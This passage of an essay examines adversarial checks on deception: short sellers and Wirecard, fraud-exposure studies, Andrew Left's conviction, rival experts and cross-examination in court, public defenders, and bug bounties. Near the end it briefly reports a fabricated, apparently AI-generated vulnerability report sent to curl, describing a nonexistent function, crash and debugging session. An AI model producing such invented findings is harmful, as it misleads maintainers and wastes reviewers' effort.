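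Jakubeit attributes BaFin's conduct to home-country bias, a national supervisor's tendency to protect a national champion from foreign attacks. Other explanations are possible, including that BaFin simply misjudged who was manipulating whom. BaFin's staff also privately traded Wirecard's shares more than any other company's in 2019 and the first half of 2020. However, Wirecard was also the most traded share among German retail investors, and the European Securities and Markets Authority found no such trading by staff directly responsible for supervising the company.

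Investors were not reliable judges either. They marked the shares down by a fifth in 2016 and then changed their minds. A short seller who had sold 1,000 shares at €42 and held on would have been €125,000 down on paper by January 2019, when the price was €167. That loss was about three times the most she could have gained. When the shares dropped below one euro in August 2020, the same position would have been about €41,000 up, before fees. She would have been right about the company from the beginning, but would have needed enough cash to keep the position open until the price fell.

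### How many frauds short sellers expose

Wirecard is a famous case, and a famous case is weak evidence of how often an arrangement works. For a broader sample, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. After further screening, 216 alleged frauds remained. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the 216 may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

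For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had triggered its exposure. In their final count, managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 cases. Others, among whom the researchers counted ordinary employees, exposed the remaining 152.

Short sellers were the hardest to count because they have good reason to hide. In the raw data they exposed only 5 of 142 cases, or 3.5%. Dyck and colleagues then looked at short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. If average short interest in the three months before the exposure was more than three standard deviations above its level a year earlier, they credited short sellers with the exposure, regardless of whom the newspapers had named. This reassigned 17 cases to short sellers, 10 of them previously credited to company management, and raised the short sellers' share to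 22 of 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Raw share (142 cases) | After crediting hidden short sellers (152 cases) | Same, weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 18.3% | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 3.5% | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 16.9% | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 15.5% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 14.1% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 11.3% | 10.5% | 7.4% |
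| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.7% |

The 14.5% figure is generous, because a burst of short selling before a scandal shows only that somebody expected bad news. That person may have heard a rumour that was already spreading and told nobody. The raw figure is surely too low, because it leaves out some short sellers who did help expose a fraud. In the 112 cases where Dyck and colleagues were surest who had exposed the fraud, the short sellers' share was 9.8%. Even at 14.5%, short sellers, whose business is finding overvalued companies, exposed fewer frauds than employees did.

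The researchers attribute this to how hard the information is to get. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while a short seller has to search through financial reports for it. In their statistical comparison, a monetary reward raised the probability that a given type of person exposed a fraud by 23 percentage points, and lacking inside access lowered it by 15. The effect of access faded when they gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because a large enough reward justifies a long search.

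Healthcare offers a rough test of what happens when people with inside access are also rewarded for exposing fraud. Under a US law on false claims against the government, a whistleblower can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered, and the law matters most in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 in other industries (14%). Short sellers exposed none of the 17. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each. There is some indirect evidence that these rewards did not attract more baseless accusations. The researchers' screens for baseless suits removed 37% of shareholder suits in healthcare and 58% in other industries, but shareholders rather than whistleblowers filed those suits. The healthcare sample is also small, with only 17 frauds.

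Auditors had access and a legal duty, but they tended to lose business when they exposed a client. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at other companies where a fraud came to light. This conflict led to later experiments on who should pay auditors. Auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which put independent directors in charge of hiring and firing auditors and barred audit firms from consulting for their clients. The 24% represents only 9 of 38 cases, and several reforms took effect at once. Still, the increase suggests that independence and liability can improve detection without anyone being paid to find fault.

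These percentages are not detection rates, because the data leave out frauds that nobody caught. The same three economists later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Short sellers exposed 22 of the 216 cases in the earlier sample, or about 10%. If that share held for all detected frauds, short sellers would have exposed roughly 3 or 4% of all frauds. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two studies define fraud differently.

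### Do short sellers speed up discovery?

Short sellers might do more to uncover fraud than the number of frauds they expose suggests, since heavy short selling is itself a warning to journalists and regulators. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that at companies that had misstated their accounts, abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most where the misconduct was severe. More short selling was associated with faster discovery and less inflation of the share price while the misstatements remained uncorrected.

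So short sellers often knew, or at least suspected the right companies. It is harder to say whether their selling caused the discovery, because they may have chosen frauds that were about to be exposed anyway. The study, too, includes only misconduct that someone eventually found.

An experiment could separate the two explanations, and the SEC had accidentally run something close to one. In a pilot between 2005 and 2007, it exempted about a third of the companies in a broad share index from price tests, which restrict short selling while a share is falling. The choice of companies was arbitrary, so any later difference between them and the rest should be due to the exemption. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that the exempted companies manipulated their reported earnings less during the pilot and returned to their earlier behavior when it ended.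 Frauds that had begun before the pilot were also more likely to be discovered at the exempted companies.

This looked like the best causal evidence that making opposed evaluators' work easier deters and exposes deception, but two later challenges have weakened it. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many researchers had used the same pilot to study different outcomes. If researchers test 50 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the pilot affected none of them, two or three will still look significant by chance. After correcting for this, they concluded that many of the published results from the pilot may be false positives.

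In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues tested how the pilot might have disciplined managers. It should have increased short interest, lowered share prices or at least frightened the managers, but they found no evidence of any of these effects. Earlier studies had already reported that removing the price tests made little difference to the amount of short selling, so a large effect on corporate accounting would be surprising. The exemption may have been too small a change to test the idea. There is good evidence that short sellers recognise misconduct before the public does, but it is still plausible rather than proven that more short selling brings more misconduct to light.

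### Profiting from false alarms

A short seller can profit from a false accusation as well as a true one if investors believe it for long enough. Suppose a company's shares stand at 100, an invented scandal sends them to 92, and the company needs a week to refute it. A manipulator who sold short at 100 and bought back at 92 on the first afternoon keeps her 8% profit even after the refutation, while investors who sold at 92 bear the loss.

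In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) looked for this pattern in 1,720 attacks that pseudonymous authors published on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Prices fell after the attacks and then reversed sharply. Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. He also found unusual trading in stock options, which let someone bet heavily on a falling price with little money, and argued that the pseudonymous authors were probably behind it.

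Readers learn to ignore a pseudonym once its author is caught lying. Using stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, Mitts found that authors avoided this by switching to a new name after readers had stopped trusting the old one. The new name had no record of mistakes, so it looked more trustworthy than it was.

A price reversal doesn't prove that an accusation was false, because investors may overreact to a true one or lose interest in it. Wirecard's shares recovered strongly after the Zatarra report, which was largely right, so an analyst classifying the report by its price pattern in 2017 would have counted it as a likely distortion. The average reversal across 1,720 cases is hard to explain unless a good number of the claims were exaggerated or invented, but the false-alarm rate of short sellers is unknown because nobody has checked the accusations one by one against the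 facts.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, the most prominent short seller to face a criminal trial, published under the name of his own firm, Citron Research. He made his reputation with early warnings about the Chinese property company Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015. On 1 June 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts of securities fraud. According to The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud*, prosecutors said he made about $20 million between 2018 and 2023 by posting about companies and quickly trading on the reaction.

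In one of the prosecutors' examples, Left took short positions in Roku, a maker of streaming boxes, early on 8 January 2019. At 9.41 that morning he posted that Roku was "uninvestible", and the price fell. He then claimed to be watching it "from the side", as if he had no money in it. The prosecutors say he made $700,000 on the short that day.

Prosecutors focused on what Left led his readers to believe about himself. They argued that ordinary investors followed him because they assumed he was backing his words with his own money, when he was already preparing to close the bet. Prosecutors also alleged that he had tipped off hedge funds for payment and hidden the arrangement with fake invoices, as The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* recounts. In private messages, he boasted that trading against his followers was like taking candy from a baby.

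Left testified in his own defence that he believed what he published and that no law barred him from trading in the minutes or hours after a post. After the verdict he wrote that nobody at the trial had shown he had lied. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that prosecutors challenged his published disclaimer because it told readers that he *may* trade at any time when he knew that he *would*. The judge instructed the jury on half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

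Carson Block, the founder of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks this instruction was a legal error. The principle comes from a Supreme Court case about what companies must disclose when they offer shares to the public, and Block argues that a commentator owes no such duty to strangers on social media. Still, the instruction has some justification. Readers who see an extreme price target and believe the author is holding out for it will treat the bet as a sign of conviction, and an author who plans to close the position within the hour is exploiting that. But closing early does not show that the author disbelieves the accusation. Anyone who bet against Wirecard in 2016 and held the position out of conviction would have faced ruin before the company collapsed.

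Left faces up to 25 years in prison for the fraud scheme alone, according to WTOP News' *Short seller Andrew Left convicted of securities fraud* (2026). The court set his sentencing for 31 August 2026, then moved it to 8 December. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* describes his request for a new trial, which the court was due to hear on 1 December. The request concerns the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, one of the companies Left had written about, who had testified that some of Left's statements about it were false. In August, the company disclosed that authorities were investigating trades in its shares by someone outside the company, and it placed the finance chief on leave. Nobody has publicly accused the finance chief of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say that the finance chief was the only witness to tie Left to outright false statements, as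 opposed to omissions, and that the jury should have known about the investigation.

If the lawyers are right about the evidence, the verdict has little bearing on how often Left's criticism of companies was mistaken. It does show that an opposed evaluator can deceive whoever is judging the target about his own interest in their decision, even if each of his claims about the target can be defended.

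Other short sellers have changed their disclosures. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its bet when it published a report. It has now added "possibly all", which Block calls the "Left Disclosure". Another firm, Kerrisdale Capital, advised readers shortly after the indictment to assume that it had sold lots of shares just before publishing and would buy lots back immediately afterwards. These notices are more honest than the old ones and should help readers discount a price target, but they don't make the accusation itself easier to check.

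### What retaliation costs the seller

The Left verdict also makes short selling riskier. Some investors told Institutional Investor that they would wait to see whether the conviction survives an appeal before deciding whether to keep money with activist short sellers. Dyck and colleagues note that, even before the verdict, a short seller who exposed a fraud risked losing access to information from other companies and facing lawsuits or investigations for spreading false information.

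Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, studied companies that fought short sellers with legal threats, lawsuits, requests for investigations or technical manoeuvres meant to force them to buy back the shares. Over the following year, these companies' shares underperformed by about 2% a month, so on average the short sellers were right that the shares were overpriced. Retaliation was therefore a bad sign about a company, though not proof of fraud, and regulators would be wrong to treat it as evidence of innocence.

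Criticizing Wirecard carried personal risks. The company sued the FT and McCrum in March 2019, and the journalists and short sellers named in BaFin's complaint faced possible prosecution for more than a year. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2020 that hackers for hire had targeted short sellers and journalists investigating Wirecard, but it did not establish who had paid them. Employees who expose fraud can fare even worse. In the sample of Dyck and colleagues, 82% of those who did so under their own names said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

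These costs fall on accurate and inaccurate accusers alike, so retaliation can drive out careful research while leaving fabrication profitable. Suppose a short seller spends €100,000 researching a report that has a 50% chance of convincing investors and would bring her €500,000 if it does. She expects to gain €150,000. If she also faces a 20% chance of a legal battle that costs €1 million, she expects to lose €50,000 and drops the project. A manipulator who invents his accusation avoids the research cost, so at the same odds he would still expect to gain €50,000.

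Critics can try to protect themselves by publishing under a pseudonym, as the Zatarra authors did, but pseudonyms also allowed the authors in Mitts's study to abandon a discredited name and start again. A court or regulator could instead protect named critics whose evidence is sound, which would require someone to examine the evidence before punishing the critic. In the Wirecard case, prosecutors spent two and a half years on the trading around the Zatarra report, and nobody checked the bank balances until 2020.

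## Opposing counsel and rival experts in court

Short sellers accused Wirecard of fraud for years but could not make it open its bank records. A court can order both sides to hand over documents, make witnesses answer questions under oath, and impose a verdict. In the United States, Britain and other countries with an English legal tradition, courts also leave it to the two sides to find evidence and challenge each other's.

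### How a trial works as a contest

Lawyers call this arrangement the adversary system. Each side investigates, then discloses what the rules require. In an American civil case, a party must hand over relevant documents that its opponent asks for, even embarrassing ones. In a criminal case, prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that helps the defendant, but the defence can usually keep quiet about damaging facts it finds. At trial, each side questions its own witnesses (direct examination), and then the other side's lawyer tries to make them concede useful points or look unreliable (cross-examination). A jury or a judge, who has gathered no evidence, decides the case.

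Under the inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, an investigating judge questions the witnesses and appoints any experts, while the lawyers mostly comment and suggest further inquiries. Many countries mix this procedure with the adversarial one. In German criminal trials, the defence lawyer works for the client, but the prosecutor has a duty to look for evidence on both sides.

Lawyers are also paid in different ways. One who takes an injury case for a third of any award is an opposed evaluator, since she earns more by proving that the other side did wrong. A public defender represents people too poor to hire a lawyer and earns the same salary whatever the jury decides. She is closer to an assigned opponent, because her role and professional duty set her against the prosecution. It is therefore usually impossible to separate the effects of opposed pay from those of opposing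 roles in evidence about trials.

### Which side searches harder

Monroe Freedman, an American scholar of legal ethics, argued in 1970 that giving each side its own advocate makes it most likely that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out". The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested this claim as part of a series of experiments collected in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. For *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern stabbing, where the only issue was whether the defendant had acted in self-defence.

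The students bought facts about the case in five rounds. Each new fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that the points they kept would count toward their pay. Half were told to win for a client, and were told that a favourable verdict would earn them more. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured his side.

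| Share of facts favourable to the student's side | Facts bought when told to win | Facts bought when told to help the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Students who were trying to win searched harder only when the evidence was against them. The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance. Together, the two sides did no better when their interests were opposed. When the evidence was lopsided and both students wanted to win, the one with the weak case bought an average of 27.5 facts and the one with the strong case bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5, compared with 42.5 for two students trying to help the judge. The judge also received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement.

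But the mix of facts changed, because students who were trying to win passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. A quarter of the weak side's 27.5 facts favoured it, or about 7, and three-quarters of the other side's 17.0 facts favoured that side, or about 13. A judge who heard only these favourable facts would get about 35% of them from the weak side, though only 25% of the evidence favoured it. Lind and colleagues measured 36%. Students told to help the judge passed on the original 25–75 split almost exactly.

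The two sides' selective evidence therefore did not cancel out, whereas it did for the naive jury whose litigants searched equally hard. Lind and colleagues saw some merit in the skew. If the first facts found are unrepresentative by chance, extra effort by the side they hurt helps correct the error, but if they are representative, that effort makes a strong case look weaker than it is.

An opposed evaluator who examines sound work is in the same position as the student with the weak case. She will probably keep looking after a neutral examiner would have stopped, which is the aim of the proposal to reward fault-finding. But her report will also make the work look worse than it is, unless the judge knows how long she searched and how much she found in its favour.

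The experiment used only one case, a controlled supply of facts and inexperienced lawyers, and it did not measure the accuracy of any verdict. The students who were trying to win had both a partisan role and a financial stake, so the results do not show which made them search.

### When an opponent knows where to look

The 1973 experiment let students buy facts that nobody was hiding, but often someone is trying to hide the important fact. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared the two procedures in laboratory disputes where one party knew a decisive fact that would hurt its own case. Questioning by the judge revealed the fact more often when only that party knew anything about it, but letting the parties question each other worked better when the opponent had some information that pointed toward it.

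As with Wirecard, a good lead matters. An opponent without one has to guess what to ask, and her questions may look like harassment.

### Experts who favour the side that hired them

Many trials depend on technical questions that jurors cannot judge, so each side hires its own expert. The law expects these experts to be impartial, even though a lawyer who wants to win chooses and pays them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them* (2016) notes that most of the evidence of partisan opinions comes from real cases, where it is hard to tell whether being hired changed an expert's opinion or the lawyer picked someone who already agreed.

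Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by deciding which side each expert worked for. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for what they thought was a state agency, at $400 for the day. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned about three weeks later. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence, and suggested that there might be more work if the consultation went well. The experts then scored the same offenders from the same files. Four guessed that the job was a sham, and the researchers discarded their scores.

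One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which runs from 0 to 40 and requires judgments about traits such as glibness. On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while the researchers expected under 3% from ordinary measurement error. A six-point difference can easily change whether someone is called a psychopath, since 30 is a common threshold.

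The other instrument, the Static-99R, relies more on facts such as past convictions, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. Across the comparisons, the largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). With a gap that large, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. According to *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a summary of the same group's research, prosecution experts are also far more likely than defence experts to interpret a given Static-99R score using comparison figures for high-risk offenders, which makes it look more alarming.

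The experts earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, so a short meeting, a sense of being on a team and perhaps the hope of future work were enough to shift their scores. Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias and that most people in the field try to be objective. Experts are also bad at spotting the bias in themselves. When the researchers later shared the scores, public employees thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to it, older experts suspected younger ones, and younger experts suspected older ones.

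The experiment had no group of experts working for a neutral court, so it can't show whether one side's experts shifted or both did. If both shifted equally, a juror could average the two opinions and lose little accuracy. But jurors may not weigh them equally. Other work by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in sexual predator cases doubt defence experts more than the state's.

Lawyers also choose their experts, which can widen the gap even if nobody is biased. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the hired gun and the unconsciously loyal team member from the outlier whose unusual views happen to suit the client. If experts' honest opinions vary randomly around the right answer, and each side consults three and calls the most favourable one to testify, the two witnesses will differ by about 1.7 standard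 deviations on average. That is twice the largest allegiance effect that Murrie and colleagues measured. A lawyer who had to disclose every expert she consulted would gain much less from this selection.

Later experiments have found weaker and less consistent effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess whether a child's account of abuse is credible. They all read the same deliberately ambiguous case after receiving a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by who had hired them. When they listed the most important evidence, those working for the defence chose more items that undermined the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but the difference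 was small and only just significant (p = 0.047).

Half the participants in this experiment also used a structured method from intelligence analysis that requires checking each piece of evidence against several rival explanations, but it did not reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert report that another group had produced allegiance with hiring letters and that a third group failed to reproduce it using the same materials. In a further study they cite, allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, so rival experts are probably most biased on the questions where a jury needs help.

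### Whether a rival expert helps the jury

An expert can point out flaws in a study that the other side's expert relies on. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this safeguard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which set out how federal judges should screen scientific testimony. The court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional way to attack shaky but admissible evidence.

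Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise unsound research. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and the soundness of the expert's research varied between versions. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version explained the flaws in the defence expert's methods. The opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, rather than of the unsound research in particular. They returned more guilty verdicts when an opposing expert testified, whether or not he discussed the defence expert's methods.

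An opposing expert lowered the jurors' trust in good and bad science alike, so they resembled the judge who cannot tell true accusations from false ones. However, they read a transcript and could neither watch experts question each other nor discuss the case in a real jury room.

### What cross-examination does to true answers

*Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews experiments that tested many lawyers' belief that an honest witness has nothing to fear from cross-examination. The experiments used children, whose testimony is often the main evidence in abuse trials. In the best known, from 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them what had happened and ended with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer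 tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong.

The questions were leading, confusing and sometimes nonsensical, in the style of real trial transcripts. The interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that she was only saying so because somebody had told her to. Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake, and their final answers were no more accurate than chance.

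A child's change of answer in that experiment would not have helped a jury judge whether the first answer was right, because the children changed right and wrong answers equally often. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better in a follow-up published in 2006. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers. If they had changed 60% of their wrong ones (an invented figure), a change would have been only 1.4 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one.

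Memory loss does not explain most of the drop in accuracy. In another experiment, children who heard the original questions a second time also became less accurate, but the drop was several times greater after cross-examination. When a different adult repeated the original questions a week after cross-examination, children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had apparently remembered the event all along and had given in to the interviewer. Adults may also be affected. In a 1988 experiment with a film of a staged abduction, adults answered cross-examination questions less accurately than direct ones.

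These experiments mostly tested children who were trying to tell the truth. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment that also included children whom adults had coached to lie, either by accusing someone of misbehaviour they hadn't seen or by denying misbehaviour they had seen. Most of the coached children lied at first. Cross-examination was better than repeated direct questions at getting those who had lied to tell the truth about the misbehaviour, but it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations.

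Cross-examination can expose lies, but its value depends partly on how common lying is. If 10 of 100 child witnesses are lying, and cross-examination makes 8 of them retract along with 18 of the 90 truthful children, most of the retractions come from truthful children. If 50 of the 100 were lying, the same rates would give 40 correct retractions and 10 mistaken ones. The defence lawyer benefits from either kind of retraction, and her job does not require her to find out which kind it is.

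The laboratory studies have limits. The children were usually questioned about an enjoyable outing rather than an assault, and they answered a few dozen questions in a familiar room at school. Zajac and colleagues point out that courtrooms and hours of questioning could make the effect worse. But the interviewers followed a script, while a lawyer adapts to the answers. In one small study, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 preschool children without a script. Many of the children who had picked up false beliefs from earlier suggestive interviews corrected them under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. In a study of real trials, 75% of the child witnesses changed at least one part of their testimony, but nobody could check which version was true.

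### Unequal counsel

Two advocates can check each other only if both have the means to prepare. A lawyer's effect is difficult to measure because rich defendants hire well-known lawyers and lawyers choose cases they expect to win. Philadelphia provided a better test. From April 1993, its public defenders took every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer, in the order the cases arrived. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four.

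Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*, studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Because some defendants changed lawyers, for instance when the public defenders had a conflict of interest, the researchers used each defendant's place in the queue, which was unrelated to the strength of his case, to estimate the effect of having a public defender. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%. The effects were much smaller when Anderson and Heaton analysed the same cases with the methods of older studies, which did not rely on random assignment.

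Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers are convicted of murder. With public defenders, the number would be about 57. The two groups should contain the same proportion of guilty people, so at least 13 outcomes in 100 depend on the lawyer. The data don't show how many of those 13 people were guilty, so it is unclear whether the stronger lawyers prevented wrongful convictions or got murderers off. Defendants in both groups were found guilty of the same number of charges overall, so public defenders probably helped their clients mainly by getting them convicted of lesser crimes and given shorter sentences.

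Public defenders and appointed lawyers had the same duty to oppose the prosecution, and neither earned a bonus for an acquittal. The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators on staff and their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. They received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 a day in court after the first half-day. In a sample of federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not seek it, the median preparation time was 436 hours, which would make a $2,000 fee worth less than $5 an hour.

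Appointed lawyers therefore had no financial reason to prepare, and some reason to go to trial even when a plea bargain would have served the client better. The system also did not limit how many cases they could accept. James Anderson worked for the Philadelphia public defenders' association from 1996 to 2004, in a unit that handled death penalty appeals, which might make some readers wary of his interpretation. But the main findings come from court records and an assignment rule he did not design.

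The adversary system inherently depends on private resources. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, concluded from a formal model that an adversarial court can always provide a given level of justice at lower social cost than an inquisitorial one. However, each side's spending on investigation depends mainly on its wealth, which may lead to too little investigation and large inequalities. In the inquisitorial system, the state controls all the spending and can set it at a better level, if it chooses to. The students in the 1973 experiment did not face this limit, since those with weak evidence could buy as many facts as they wanted.

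### How defenders of the adversary system reply

Defenders of the system argue that it has safeguards against these problems, such as the judge's power to exclude bad evidence before the jury hears it. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if the expert's specialised knowledge would help the jury and the expert has applied appropriate methods properly. The rule can keep out unqualified witnesses, but it does much less about allegiance, since the experts in Murrie's experiment were qualified, had just been trained, and used two of the most common instruments in their field.

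American judges can also appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. German courts do so routinely, and since 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required experts who assess witnesses' credibility to rule out other explanations before accepting an account. A court-appointed expert has no client to please, but if he makes a mistake, there may be no rival with a reason to find it. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants working for the court made choices of evidence that fell between those of the other two groups but did not differ significantly from either. Some Australian courts keep the rival experts and have them testify together, answering each other directly, in sessions that lawyers call "hot tubs". This at least makes it harder for them to leave each other's points unanswered. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a judge also rely on direct replies.

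The burden of proof is another safeguard. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a confusing contest between experts ought to end in an acquittal, which most legal systems regard as the lesser error. But in Levett and Kovera's experiment, the added confusion helped the prosecution, because it made jurors doubt a defence expert. The 1973 experiment also counts against this argument, because the adversary arrangement helped whichever side had the weaker evidence, and so would help a prosecutor with a poor case too. When one student tried to win and the other tried to help the judge, the arrangement consistently favoured the student trying to win, and a balanced set of facts reached the judge as 60–40 in that student's favour. Lind and colleagues therefore suggested that a partisan defence lawyer facing a neutral prosecutor may be the best way to give defendants a constant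 advantage, if that is the aim.

Freedman's later argument, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), depends less on accuracy. He treats the American adversary system as part of the country's constitutional order, which guarantees a defendant a lawyer, a jury and the chance to confront the witnesses against him. A government that brings false charges is unlikely to investigate itself well, and a judge who runs the investigation is also a government official. A defence lawyer in the courtroom has a duty to assume that the state may be wrong. The German financial regulator's pursuit of Wirecard's critics shows that the worry about the state investigating itself also applies to democracies.

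A neutral investigator's mistakes may favour whoever appointed him, which is a good reason to keep an opponent even if the investigator would make fewer mistakes on average. How much an opponent helps a particular defendant depends on the lawyer he gets. In February 2012, Philadelphia raised the flat fee for lead lawyers in death penalty cases to $10,000 but left the old rates in place for all other murder cases.

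## Bug bounties and payment per flaw

Companies that run a bug bounty promise outsiders money for each security flaw they find in the company's software, but nothing for the hours spent looking. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers, by contrast, earned the same flat fee however hard they looked for evidence. Programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, paid researchers $81 million in the year to June 2025, up 13% on the year before, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*.

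### From scope to disclosure

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the size of the rewards. Suppose a researcher finds that she can read other customers' invoices by changing a number in a web address. She sends the company a private report with the exact steps. A triage team, working for the company or the platform, follows those steps on its own system. It decides whether the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported, and how serious it is. The company then pays the researcher, normally only if she reported the flaw first, and repairs it. Publication comes last, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before customers have the repair.

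The triager in this example can judge the report by reproducing the flaw, which takes two test accounts and a few minutes. He doesn't have to trust the researcher or understand how she found the flaw, which may have taken her a month. Her demonstration is verifiable evidence as long as he runs it himself, since she could make up everything in a written account. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, dissected one fabricated report in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report described a flaw in a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen, and an invented debugging session.

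The person who judges a bounty report usually works for the company whose software is being tested, which would not be acceptable in court. The company saves money whenever its triagers reject a valid report or rate it as minor. Researchers can punish this by moving to another company's programme or, if they are unscrupulous, by selling the flaw to criminals. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) recommends quick and predictable payment, partly to reduce the temptation to sell.

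### What the money has bought

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

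Both programmes appeared more cost-effective than hiring full-time researchers, and SecurityWeek reported the advantage as anywhere from two to hundreds of times. Most recipients collected only one reward, and few could have made a living from bug hunting. Google usually paid small rewards but occasionally a large one, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Google got more flaws for its money, but the two companies' browsers differ too much for this to show which way of paying is better.

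As with corporate fraud, these shares are not detection rates. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) also point out that a count of reports does not measure the gain in security. If the company's own staff would have found a flaw before any attacker did, paying a bounty for it added very little security.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large private dataset from HackerOne and found support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in that finding.

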